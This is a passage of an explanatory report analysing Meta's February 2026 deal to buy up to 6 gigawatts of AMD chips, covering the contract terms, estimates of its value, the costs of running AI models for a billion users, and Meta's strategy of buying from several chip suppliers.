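# Why Meta bought AMD chips in February 2026: running AI models and using several suppliers

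## What Meta and AMD announced in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it had agreed the day before to install up to 6 gigawatts of artificial intelligence (AI) chips from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) over five years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said the company made the deal to get efficient chips for running AI models and to spread its computing over more suppliers. A week earlier Meta had announced a long-term partnership with Nvidia, AMD's much larger rival, for millions of chips.

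### The companies and the chips

Meta, which began in 2004 as a social network, has recently spent heavily to catch up with Google and OpenAI in AI. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale, hired Scale's chief executive to help lead a "superintelligence" team, and bought the start-up Manus in December 2025 (Chapman, 2026, *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*).

AMD, based in Santa Clara, California, sells EPYC central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software, and Instinct graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were first used for video games and carry out many simple calculations at once. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. A chip built for that arithmetic is called an accelerator, and GPUs are the most common kind. Nvidia took an early lead in adapting GPUs to AI and has kept it. AMD is smaller but growing fast. Kovar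 (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that AMD's data centre revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 64% of the company's total, up from 47% a year before.

Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request, rank a post or carry out a task. A company trains a given model once, or a few times, but runs it whenever anybody uses it, so the amount of inference rises with the number of users and how much each of them asks for. Industry analysts expect the market for inference hardware to be far larger than the market for training equipment, according to Reuters, in *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026). Many GPUs can do both jobs, so an order for GPUs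 does not by itself show how the buyer plans to use them.

### Why the order is in gigawatts

The contract gives the quantity of chips in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. Power is the main constraint on a large data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* ranks it as the most important measure of such a site, because the supply of electricity largely determines where a company can build. A count of chips would also mean little in a contract that spans several generations, since each generation differs in speed and power use.

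One gigawatt is roughly the average electricity use of Seattle, according to Epoch AI, or of about 750,000 homes, according to Reuters. Epoch AI also estimated that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run. Meta's six-gigawatt order, if AMD delivers all of it, would equal a fifth of that.

The conversion from gigawatts to chips is approximate. One method multiplies a chip's power rating by the number of chips, then adds an allowance for servers, networking and cooling; Epoch AI does this by multiplying by 2.5. Another method starts from the rack, the cabinet that holds the chips. A standard Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs draws over 100 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power fewer than 10,000 racks, or fewer than 720,000 GPUs, and cooling reduces the number further. The trade publication The Next Platform, in *Some More Game Theory, This Time On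 The AMD-Meta Platforms Deal* (2026), uses 500,000 to 600,000 GPUs per gigawatt, depending on the chip.

### The terms

In a joint press release, the two companies described a "multi-year, multi-generation" agreement (AMD, 2026). Deliveries of GPUs for the first gigawatt were to begin in the second half of 2026. The GPU is based on AMD's MI450 generation and customised for Meta. It goes into Helios, a rack system that AMD and Meta designed together, which joins 72 GPUs with processors and networking. The racks run ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs. Dina (2026) reported in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* that the first racks were working at Meta by late October.

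Meta will also buy two generations of AMD's central processors. It will be a lead customer for the first, code-named Venice, which goes into the Helios racks. The second, Verano, has optimisations for particular workloads, and Meta's version is meant to combine high performance with low energy use. The Next Platform expects Meta to also use many of these processors outside the AI racks, to run Facebook and Instagram day to day.

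AMD was already a supplier to Meta. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors on a call that morning that Meta had already installed millions of EPYC processors and "hundreds of megawatts" of the older MI300 and MI350 GPUs. The new deal is legally the eighth amendment to a purchase agreement that the companies signed in May 2023. It increases the scale from hundreds of megawatts to as many as six thousand.

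Meta has committed to buying much less than the headline figure. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, the binding commitment covers only "the initial one (1) gigawatt equivalent" of GPUs. Meta may buy them itself or through affiliates and authorised third parties, which seems to allow another company to own the chips and run them on Meta's behalf. AMD's summary of the terms does not explain how many chips make up a "gigawatt equivalent", or whether the measure includes cooling. The filing also records a warrant, which gives Meta the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each as its chip purchases grow and other conditions are met.

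On the investor call, Mark Lipacis, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked Su whether Meta could opt out of the other five gigawatts or had accepted a "take or pay" clause, which would oblige it to pay even for chips it declined. Su did not answer directly. She repeated that the agreement was for 6 gigawatts over five years, that "the first gigawatt is committed", and that AMD had very good visibility in the near term. The Next Platform expects the companies to put the remainder under contract in stages up to 2030, an average of 1.25 gigawatts a year from 2027. The deal is therefore best understood as a firm order for one gigawatt with a plan for five more. Meta can presumably slow down or stop if the first chips disappoint or if it needs less computing than it now expects.

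AMD's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was also for 6 gigawatts. Another analyst asked whether the two orders overlapped. Su said they did not, and that the new agreement was for Meta's own workloads.

### What the deal is worth

AMD has not published a total. Su told investors to expect "double digit billions per gigawatt", and the finance chief, Jean Hu, said "significant double digit billions". Su declined to be more specific, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). Taken literally, "double digit billions" could mean anything from $10 billion to $99 billion per gigawatt, or $60 billion to nearly $600 billion for all six gigawatts.

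Journalists and analysts gave different estimates of the deal's value. Reuters reported "up to $60 billion" without explaining how it got that number, but it equals six gigawatts multiplied by $10 billion, the smallest double-digit figure. If Reuters calculated it that way, "up to" is misleading, because $60 billion would be the least that a full deployment could bring in. Chapman, writing for the Associated Press, put the potential value at more than $100 billion, which requires at least $16.7 billion per gigawatt. Wolfe Research analysts estimated $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, according to Neowin's *AMD lands massive 100+ billion GPU deal with Meta*.

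The Next Platform estimated that six gigawatts would require 3.3 million GPUs, based on 550,000 GPUs per gigawatt, the middle of its range. At an assumed average price of $35,000 each, the GPUs would cost $115.5 billion, or $23.1 billion a year for five years.

| Estimate | Per gigawatt | Six gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | $10 billion (implied) | up to $60 billion |
| Chapman, for the Associated Press | at least $16.7 billion (implied) | more than $100 billion |
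| Wolfe Research, in Neowin | $15–20 billion | $90–120 billion |
| The Next Platform | $19.25 billion | $115.5 billion |

The Next Platform's estimate depends on two guesses, the number of chips and their price. Using either end of its range for the number gives a total of $105 billion or $126 billion, a fairly small difference. The price has more effect. For 3.3 million GPUs to total $60 billion, AMD would have to sell them for about $18,000 each, roughly half the price The Next Platform assumed. That, together with Hu's word "significant", makes about $100 billion more plausible than $60 billion for the full six gigawatts. Meta has committed to buy only part of that, worth between $10 billion and $20 billion on the same estimates.

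The figures leave out some of Meta's costs. Su gave hers for "let's call it the GPUs", so the central processors that Meta buys for other purposes may be extra. Meta must also pay for storage, networking, buildings and power supply, and much of that money goes to other companies. The Next Platform puts the computing equipment alone at about $35 billion per gigawatt, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says a complete data centre typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt. Part of the discrepancy is probably because Epoch AI divides by the power of the entire facility, including cooling, so each of its gigawatts covers fewer servers.

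### Zuckerberg's two claims

In his published comment on the deal, Zuckerberg said that Meta would work with AMD to "deploy efficient inference compute and deliver personal superintelligence". "Personal superintelligence" is his name for very capable AI that serves each person's own goals. He also called the agreement "an important step for Meta as we diversify our compute" and said he hoped for a long partnership.

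The claim that Meta bought AMD chips to run AI models is separate from the claim that it bought them to diversify its suppliers. Meta could have bought all its inference chips from Nvidia, or it could have diversified by buying AMD chips for training. Evidence that Meta runs finished models on AMD hardware would support the first claim but would not settle the second, because a company can add a supplier and still depend on the old one for nearly everything.

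The claim about inference is also imprecise. Zuckerberg gave no measure of "efficient", which might refer to the cost of each answer, the electricity it uses, or both. In the joint press release the word "inference" occurs only in his comment; elsewhere AMD wrote of the "development and deployment" of models, and development includes training. Su told investors that the MI450 and Helios were in testing with "the latest inference and training workloads". However, Reuters also linked the chips to inference, reporting that Meta had contributed to the design of the MI450 and describing that design as optimised for inference. The Decoder likewise took inference to be the focus of the deal, and pointed to the billions of users Meta has to serve. Meta seems to have bought the chips mainly for inference, but it did not promise to use them only for that.

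Meta described the purchase in its announcement as part of a "portfolio-based approach to infrastructure", which combines hardware from several partners with MTIA, Meta's own family of AI chips. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, told reporters that Meta would keep buying from other vendors and developing its own processors.

In its announcement, Meta did not say how much of the 6 gigawatts of AMD chips would serve chatbots, how much would choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram, or how much, if any, would go to training. It also did not say what share of its computing comes from AMD, Nvidia or MTIA. Anyone testing Zuckerberg's reasons therefore has to piece together evidence from executives' remarks, company filings and what Meta has done since.

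There are three possible explanations for the purchase. The first is that Meta needed a lot of capacity for inference, and AMD's chips suited the work. The second is that Meta wanted several suppliers so that a shortage or a late product at one would do less damage. The third, which neither company put forward, is that Meta bought from AMD largely because AMD made the price attractive, above all through the warrant. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, told Reuters that Meta was locking in supply and moving away from dependence on a single vendor, but also that AMD's willingness to give up a 10% stake suggested it "could be struggling to generate organic demand".

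## Meta's case for buying chips to run its models

Zuckerberg tied the AMD purchase to "personal superintelligence", so the argument that Meta needed chips for inference depends on what he means by the phrase and how much computing it would take. The strongest version is that running an AI all day for each of a billion people would take far more computing than training it. AMD's chips would suit inference because they have a lot of fast memory.

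### Personal superintelligence and Muse

Zuckerberg set out the idea in Meta's July 2025 open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that helps them achieve their goals, create things and be a better friend. He wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He expected people's main computers to be glasses that see what the wearer sees, hear what they hear and interact with them throughout the day.

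The plan requires a lot of inference, which the letter does not mention. An AI that knows each user and follows what that user is doing cannot give everybody the same stored answer, so Meta has to run the model separately for each person. Glasses that respond all day would need the model to run often.

The first product built on the idea is Muse, which Meta announced on 8 September 2026. Muse is an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and long-running than a typical chatbot. Most of what people need from Muse is free, so Meta pays much of the cost of running it.

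In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told the podcast Cheeky Pint that his Muse constantly searches for obscure teas and buys some every week from farms in Taiwan or Japan. Zuckerberg uses his as a mixed martial arts coach. Muse writes its own code to pull still frames from video of him in his gym, then gives him advice in the one-minute break between rounds. He complained to it that 30 seconds was too long to wait. In both cases the model does much more work than the user sees, and Zuckerberg also needs it to respond quickly.

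### Training costs and running costs

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rough formula for the amount of inference is:

tokens per day = users × requests per user × tokens per request

If the number of users, the tasks per user and the computing per task each double, the computing needed for inference rises eightfold, while the cost of training the model stays the same. Agents could raise all three because they are meant for billions of people, can start work without a request, and may take many steps to finish a single task.

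Zuckerberg made a similar argument to investors in October 2026. He described training as a large fixed cost and argued that once Meta has a leading model, it should take on as much high-margin inference as it can, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a translation of the call by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. He also said Meta was building enough capacity over the next few years to serve more than a billion people.

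The weakness in this argument is that Meta keeps training new models. By October it had released several versions of its Muse Spark model within months, followed by the larger Muse Wonder, and was developing an even larger one. Because the fixed cost of training recurs every few months, it is a large part of the budget. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg told analysts that "a substantial amount of the compute" went towards training and that Meta's existing business and new products shared the rest, but he gave no percentages. Training an agent also involves some of the same work as running one, because the model practises tasks by generating tokens and learns from the results.

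Meta also placed the AMD order before it had much to run. Zuckerberg said in October that Muse took about eight months to go from an idea on a whiteboard to a finished product, so work would have started around January 2026, roughly a month before the deal. He recalled on the podcast that Meta had decided at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or $200 billion although "we haven't seen the models yet". On an earnings call in October 2025, Meta (2025) had described a deliberate strategy of building capacity early to be ready for the most optimistic forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive. The order was therefore a bet on future inference, since Meta could not yet measure how people used Muse.

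### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To answer a request, the chip combines the weights with the text so far and calculates which token should come next. It does this in two stages.

In the first stage, the chip processes the prompt, which includes the user's request and any accompanying documents, earlier messages or instructions. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can work on all its tokens together. It fetches a weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens. Because the chip does so much arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches, the speed of the arithmetic usually determines how long this stage takes. The chip also saves some intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache, so that it does not have to process the prompt again.

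In the second stage, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, it has to fetch the weights and the cache from memory again. The processor does little arithmetic on each piece of data in this stage, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

For this reason accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged beside the processor. Its size determines how large a model the chip can hold and how many conversations it can keep open. Its bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver each second, determines how quickly the model produces tokens. AMD's white paper on the new chips describes AI work as increasingly constrained by memory and data movement rather than raw computing speed. AMD has a commercial reason to emphasise memory, since that is where its chip is strongest. But *AMD takes the wraps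 off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, in the trade publication Tom's Hardware, also treats memory bandwidth and keeping data close to the processor as the main influences on inference speed.

### A worked example

The standard GPU in AMD's MI450 generation, the MI455X, has 432 gigabytes (GB) of memory with a bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes (23,300 GB) per second. Meta's customised version may differ.

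Suppose a model has 200 billion weights and each takes up one byte, so that the model occupies 200 GB. If the chip uses every weight for every token, it must read 200 GB per token. The most it could produce for a single user is:

23,300 GB per second ÷ 200 GB per token ≈ 116 tokens per second

The arithmetic could go much faster. Each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 400 billion operations in all. The chip's peak speed with one-byte numbers is about 20 quadrillion operations per second, enough for 50,000 tokens per second. With one user, the processor would do useful arithmetic about 0.2% of the time.

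Operators deal with this by batching, or producing the next token for many users in the same step. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but each user still needs a separate cache. If each cache takes up 1 GB, the 232 GB left after the weights would hold caches for 232 users. In each step the chip would read all 432 GB of its memory, which it could do 54 times per second. Each user would get 54 tokens per second instead of 116, but the chip would produce about 12,500 in total, cutting the cost of a token by a factor of more than a hundred.

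According to Tom's Hardware, the first version of Rubin, Nvidia's competing GPU, has 288 GB of memory. After storing the same model, it would have room for 88 users. AMD's chip has 1.5 times as much memory but room for 2.6 times as many users. This advantage shrinks in large systems, where many GPUs can share one copy of the weights. In the 72-GPU racks that both companies sell, AMD's has room for about 1.5 times as many users.

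Many recent models use mixture of experts, a design that divides the weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. If the model in the example used a tenth of its weights per token, the chip would read 20 GB instead of 200, and the limit for one user would rise to about 1,165 tokens per second. All 200 GB would still have to be in memory, because the next token might use any group. In a large batch, different users' tokens use different groups, so the chip still reads most of the weights.

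These speeds are upper limits because they leave out the time GPUs spend exchanging data and the inefficiency of real software. A cache can also be much larger or smaller than 1 GB.

### How much power a billion users would need

The same approach gives a rough idea of what could fill 6 gigawatts. The calculation needs several assumptions, some of them little better than guesses:

- **Output:** each GPU produces 4,000 tokens per second, about a third of the limit in the batching example.
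- **Power:** a Helios rack of 72 GPUs draws 245 kilowatts, a figure from the small news site AlgeriaTech, and cooling and other equipment add a fifth.
- **Peaks:** the busiest time of day needs twice the average capacity.
- **Prompts:** only the tokens that the model produces count, and processing the prompt is free.

On these assumptions, a rack produces 288,000 tokens per second using 294 kilowatts, so each token takes about one joule. If a billion people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would need 10 trillion tokens a day, or 116 million per second. At one joule each, that would take 116 megawatts.

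| Tokens per person per day | Average power | Capacity for peaks | Capacity for peaks if tokens took a tenth of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.12 GW | 0.23 GW | 0.02 GW |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 GW | 23 GW | 2.3 GW |

Ten thousand tokens a day is about 7,500 English words, enough for a good deal of conversation with a chatbot. If a billion people each used that many, they would need only about 4% of the AMD order. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, more than anybody could read in a day. Only agents that work mostly out of sight, checking websites, writing code or watching video, would use that many. With an allowance for peaks, the full 6 gigawatts would give a billion people about 260,000 tokens a day each. So if Meta means to use the whole order to run Muse and its other assistants, it must be expecting people to use agents as well as chat.

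The energy per token is the least certain number. A larger model, or one that keeps longer conversations in memory, could easily need several times as much. Leaving out prompts also makes the estimate too low, since agents take in long documents and web pages. In a test case AMD uses for its own estimates, the model reads four tokens for each one it writes. But Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that he expected Muse to use computing at least ten times more efficiently within a year. If so, even a million tokens a day for each of a billion people would need less than half of the 6 gigawatts, unless lower costs led people to use Muse more.

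If AlgeriaTech's figure of 245 kilowatts per rack is right, a gigawatt would run about 4,100 racks, or 294,000 GPUs, before any allowance for cooling. The Next Platform assumed 550,000. Meta would get far fewer chips, and each would have to cost more for the deal to be worth the same amount.

### Demand so far

Actual use of Muse is still far below these numbers. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by late October 2026. Zuckerberg said about a quarter of them used it on any given day. If those 2.5 million people each used a million tokens a day, serving them would take about 58 megawatts at peak on the assumptions above, or 1% of the AMD order.

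Even so, Zuckerberg acknowledged that Muse was using a huge amount of computing, and Meta had not yet launched it worldwide. This suggests that one joule per token may be too low an estimate for the models Muse uses, or that its users use more than a million tokens a day. Either would strengthen the case for buying inference chips. It might also mean that Muse is expensive compared with the revenue it brings in, a problem that more chips would not solve.

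According to Veiga, 3.64 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps each day, so a billion Muse users would be less than a third of the potential audience. Meta can offer Muse to people who already use its apps, and Muse already works inside WhatsApp.

Muse is only one source of demand. In July 2026, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that a large language model now processes every public post in Instagram's feed and every public Reel, its short videos, to work out what each is about. More than a million businesses were using Meta's automated agents each week to talk to customers or complete sales. This inference grows with the number of posts and messages, whether or not anyone adopts a personal agent. (The older ranking and recommendation models also need inference, and how much of that runs on AMD chips is a separate matter.)

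Meta's 2026 disclosures fit part of the analysts' forecast, cited by Reuters, that inference hardware will far outsell training hardware. Zuckerberg said in July that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and that other companies had offered to buy computing from Meta for well above what it had paid. Li expected capacity to remain tight across the industry for the foreseeable future. But the shortage does not show whether buyers want computing for inference or training, and training still took a substantial share of Meta's own computing five months after the deal.

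The shortage makes the purchase less risky, because if Muse grows slowly, Meta can use the chips for advertising, training or business customers, or rent them out. That flexibility is a good reason to buy general-purpose chips, but it weakens the claim that Meta chose AMD's specifically for inference.

### What suits AMD's chips to inference

On paper, the MI455X is ahead of Nvidia's Rubin on the measures that matter most for inference, though by very different margins. Tom's Hardware gives these figures:

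| | AMD MI455X | Nvidia Rubin | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 432 GB | 288 GB | 50% |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 6% |
| Peak arithmetic, 8-bit numbers (quadrillion operations per second) | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15% |
| Memory per rack of 72 GPUs | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | 50% |

AMD's main advantage over Nvidia is that its racks hold much more memory. Storing a model of two trillion weights, at one byte each, would take at least five of AMD's GPUs or seven of Nvidia's. More memory also leaves room for longer conversations, such as those an agent builds up when it works on a task for hours. AMD's lead in bandwidth, which sets the speed of each answer, is small.

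Meta would have seen a somewhat different comparison when it signed. In October 2025, AMD was promising the same 432 GB but only 19.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, less than Rubin now has, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helios rack-scale AI hardware platform at OCP Global Summit 2025* (2025). AMD later raised the bandwidth by about a fifth. As a partner in the design, Meta may have known that a faster version was coming, but in February 2026 the public argument for the chip was its memory size.

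A model too large for one GPU has to be split among several, which then exchange results many times for every token. Slow connections between them would cancel out much of the benefit of fast memory. AMD's previous GPU, the MI355X, came in closely connected groups of eight, with 1.07 terabytes per second of connection speed for each GPU. The Helios rack connects 72 GPUs at 3.6 terabytes per second each. AMD was catching up with Nvidia, which already offered racks of 72 connected GPUs. Splitting a model can also speed up individual answers. If eight GPUs each held an eighth of the 200 GB model, they could all read their parts at once, and the limit for one user would rise from 116 tokens per second to about 930, not counting the time spent on communication.

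In *AAI 2026* (2026), a July press release for its annual AI event, AMD claimed that Helios produces up to 30% more inference tokens per dollar than the leading competitor, named in a footnote as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. According to the footnote, the figure is an estimate by AMD's own laboratory. AMD modelled one case, in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, takes in 32,000 tokens and generates 8,000. It then divided the estimated output by the projected hourly cost of each system's GPUs.

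That makes the 30% weak evidence about Meta's costs, because Meta runs its own models and pays a negotiated price instead of a projected market rate. Speed alone probably doesn't explain the result either, since AMD leads by only 6% in bandwidth and 15% in 8-bit arithmetic. The extra memory could explain some of the difference by allowing larger batches, but a lower assumed price per GPU may well explain part of it. If so, the claim is partly that AMD's chips are cheaper, which is hard to separate from the view that Meta bought them for their price.

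Tom's Hardware also warned against inferring too much from peak speeds. AMD admitted in a briefing that real performance would probably be much lower, and how much lower depends largely on software. Meta has more engineers to work on the software than most customers do, and it had already used earlier AMD GPUs, but AMD's estimate of tokens per dollar does not appear to include the cost of that work.

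AMD's 30% figure measures only dollars, and Zuckerberg may have meant electricity as well. AMD wrote in its white paper that it had redesigned every part of the MI455X to use energy more efficiently, but it was comparing the chip with its own earlier ones.

### Whether the MI450 is an inference chip

The chip's large memory and its speed with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers fit Reuters' report that Meta contributed to an inference-optimised design. These numbers take up less memory than longer ones and are now common in inference. According to Tom's Hardware, the MI455X is up to four times as fast as the MI355X with them, but only about twice as fast with 16-bit numbers.

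AMD's white paper, however, describes the MI455X as suitable for training the most advanced models as well as running them. Joining 72 GPUs greatly speeds up inference for large models, but AMD wrote that "the benefits are even greater" for training. Training a large model gains a lot from better connections because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data. AMD also added a feature intended to make training with 4-bit numbers practical.

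The two accounts are compatible if Meta's contribution adapted a general-purpose chip for inference without making it specialised. A buyer that wanted only the cheapest inference might have preferred a more specialised chip, such as Meta's own MTIA. By choosing a GPU, Meta kept the option of using the same hardware for training.

### Ordinary processors for agents

Agents also need a lot of work from central processors (CPUs), which helps explain why the AMD deal includes them. Often, a GPU runs the language model, which outputs an action such as opening a web page, running code or searching a file. A CPU then carries out the action, and the result goes back to the GPU as part of the next prompt.

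Muse needs more inference than a chatbot does. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that takes up part of a real server. The machine has its own browser and a store for the user's data. Meta chose this design so that no agent can reach another person's files. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel probably uses a language model too, in which case its checks add to the inference.

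The largest of AMD's new Venice processors can run 512 threads, or streams of instructions, at once and uses 400 watts. If a billion people had a Muse, a tenth of them were active at once and each active user needed one thread, a rough estimate is that Meta would need about 195,000 of these processors, drawing 78 megawatts. One thread is probably too few for a modern browser. With eight threads each, the total would be about 1.6 million processors and 625 megawatts, not counting memory or cooling. That is far less than the 23 gigawatts in the heaviest case for GPUs, but more than the GPUs would need if people used only 10,000 tokens a day.

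AMD claims that its new processors can run more agents per watt, per dollar and per rack than competing ones. According to its footnotes, it estimated the number of agents from each processor's thread count rather than by running agents. Real agents may instead be limited by memory or by the websites they use. The 18 Venice processors in each Helios rack mainly supply the GPUs with data, so most of the virtual machines would probably run on separate servers. In July 2026, Meta was still testing the new processors in its laboratories and had begun trying its workloads on Helios racks.

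## Meta's case for buying from several suppliers

Zuckerberg's second reason for the AMD deal was to diversify Meta's computing. Meta calls this a portfolio approach. It buys accelerators from several companies, designs some of its own, and tries to use each kind for the work that suits it. By late 2026 it was running models on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google as well as on its own MTIA chips.

### The portfolio argument

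When it announced the AMD deal, Meta wrote that diversifying its partners and technology would make its infrastructure "more resilient and flexible". Santosh Janardhan, its head of infrastructure, told reporters that Meta is building on a scale that requires several vendors and that every chip maker ends up with "sort of a seat at the table", according to Reuters. Two weeks later, when it presented new versions of MTIA, Meta (2026) added that no single chip could meet all its needs. Meta is therefore making three arguments, which do not support the AMD purchase equally well: several suppliers protect it against delays, give it access to more chips, and let it match chips to tasks.

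Splitting an order between two suppliers can reduce Meta's risk of getting no chips in a given year, but it doesn't make the chips arrive sooner on average. Suppose Meta expects 2 gigawatts of chips in a year, and each supplier has a 20% chance of delivering a year late. If one supplier has the whole order, there is a 20% chance that Meta gets nothing that year. If two suppliers have a gigawatt each, and their delays are unrelated, that chance falls to 4%. But there is also a 32% chance that exactly one supplier is late and Meta gets only 1 gigawatt, so the average delivery that year is 1.6 gigawatts with either one supplier or two.

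The protection also depends on the second order being large. If Meta ordered 1.8 gigawatts from one company and 0.2 from another, it would still have a 20% chance of missing at least nine-tenths of its chips.

The suppliers' delays are partly related because they depend on some of the same companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the main processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and MTIA. All of them except the older MTIA chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies produce. Broadcom, the American chip company that develops MTIA with Meta, also has a long-term agreement to develop and supply Google's TPUs, according to TechSpot. Buying from several suppliers helps if one company has a design fault or delivers a rack late, but it would help much less in a memory shortage or an earthquake in Taiwan.

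The argument about total supply is simpler. Chip companies reserve memory and production at TSMC well in advance. However much Meta is willing to pay, Nvidia can sell it only part of what it has reserved, because other customers want chips too. By also buying from AMD and Google, Meta can draw on their reservations. This gives Meta a larger share of the world's chips but doesn't increase the total, at least at first. A five-year order might eventually increase it, since it gives AMD a reason to reserve more. Of the three arguments, this one is closest to Janardhan's remark, and it doesn't require Meta to be unhappy with Nvidia.

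Matching chips to tasks makes sense because Meta's models differ so much. Ranking and recommendation models use enormous tables that represent each user, post and advertisement as a list of numbers. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) points out that these models need a lot of memory, but that it doesn't have to be extremely fast. The second-generation MTIA, from 2024, therefore has 128 GB of cheap low-power memory and uses only 90 watts. A language model would run slowly on this chip. Meta's newer MTIA 300 has 216 GB of high-bandwidth memory and uses 800 watts.

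Engineers at Meta and Google take the same view of generative AI, the models that produce text, images or video. In *TorchTPU*, a set of conference slides, van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026) wrote that training and inference need different kinds of computing and that "mixed fleets are the new standard". They were presenting software for running models on Google's chips, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

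Some independent measurements support them. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested Google's seventh-generation TPU on agent-like tasks with long conversations. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, reported that on GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, the TPU produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 or AMD's MI355X when all used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips produced the most tokens per dollar when they used 4-bit numbers, but with some loss of accuracy. The cheapest chip therefore depended on the number format and the accuracy required. The ranking can also change quickly. After losing to the TPU on another model, Nvidia had engineers and AI agents work on its software day and night. Meta has to order chips years ahead, so it cannot match them to models as precisely as a benchmark might suggest.

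The matching argument is a good reason to build MTIA but a weaker reason to buy from AMD. AMD's GPUs have more memory than Nvidia's, but both companies sell general-purpose chips that are close substitutes. AMD is therefore valuable mainly as a source of chips when Meta's main supplier is late or sold out.

### Nvidia

On 17 February 2026 Meta and Nvidia announced a partnership covering millions of GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and its successor, Rubin. The companies did not disclose the terms, but analysts thought the deal was probably worth tens of billions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026). Meta was already one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

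The "millions" of GPUs in Meta's deal with Nvidia must mean at least two million. A gigawatt can power fewer than 720,000 GPUs in standard Nvidia racks, so two million would need at least 2.8 gigawatts. That is nearly three times the one gigawatt Meta has firmly committed to buy from AMD, though Nvidia and Meta did not say how much of their deal is binding.

Besides GPUs, the deal includes Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet switches and InfiniBand equipment, which connect large groups of GPUs, and its security products, which Meta will use for AI features in apps such as WhatsApp. Buying the network and the chips from one company can make a system easier to run, but it also makes the buyer more dependent on that company.

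Meta also agreed to buy large numbers of Grace, Nvidia's central processor. Customers normally install Grace beside Nvidia's GPUs, where it manages the system and prepares work for them. Nvidia said Meta would be the first company to deploy Grace without GPUs and would add the next processor, Vera, in 2027. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, saw this as support for Nvidia's strategy of supplying both kinds of chip. AMD had already sold Meta millions of central processors, so in that market Meta was diversifying away from AMD and towards Nvidia.

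Zuckerberg described Meta's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom in similar terms. He said the Nvidia partnership would help with "delivering personal superintelligence to everyone in the world", SiliconANGLE reported. A week later he said the AMD deal would "deliver personal superintelligence", and in April he used nearly the same words about Broadcom. The phrase therefore does not explain why Meta chose AMD. His AMD statement differed in mentioning "efficient inference compute" and diversifying.

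That difference is only weak evidence about Meta's plans, because Nvidia's GPUs run inference too. A chief executive would also be unlikely to describe a bigger order from his main supplier as a step towards diversification, whatever else he planned to buy.

### MTIA and Broadcom

Meta's own chips are the oldest part of its portfolio strategy, and their history shows why Meta wants alternatives. In 2022 it scrapped an in-house chip that had missed internal targets, ordered Nvidia GPUs instead and redesigned several data centres to fit them, according to a Reuters report that Rijo cites. Meta presented the first MTIA chip in 2023. By March 2026 it had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, which ran models that choose posts and advertisements. Susan Li, the finance chief, told a conference that Meta had started with those models because "some of our workloads really are very customized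 to us", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026).

On 11 March Meta announced four new versions of its own MTIA chip, planned about six months apart. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026), Meta aimed to diversify its hardware, rely less on outside chipmakers and cut costs. The table shows the plan from Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026).

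| Chip | Main work | Memory bandwidth (MTIA 300 = 1) | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking and recommendation models | 1 | In production |
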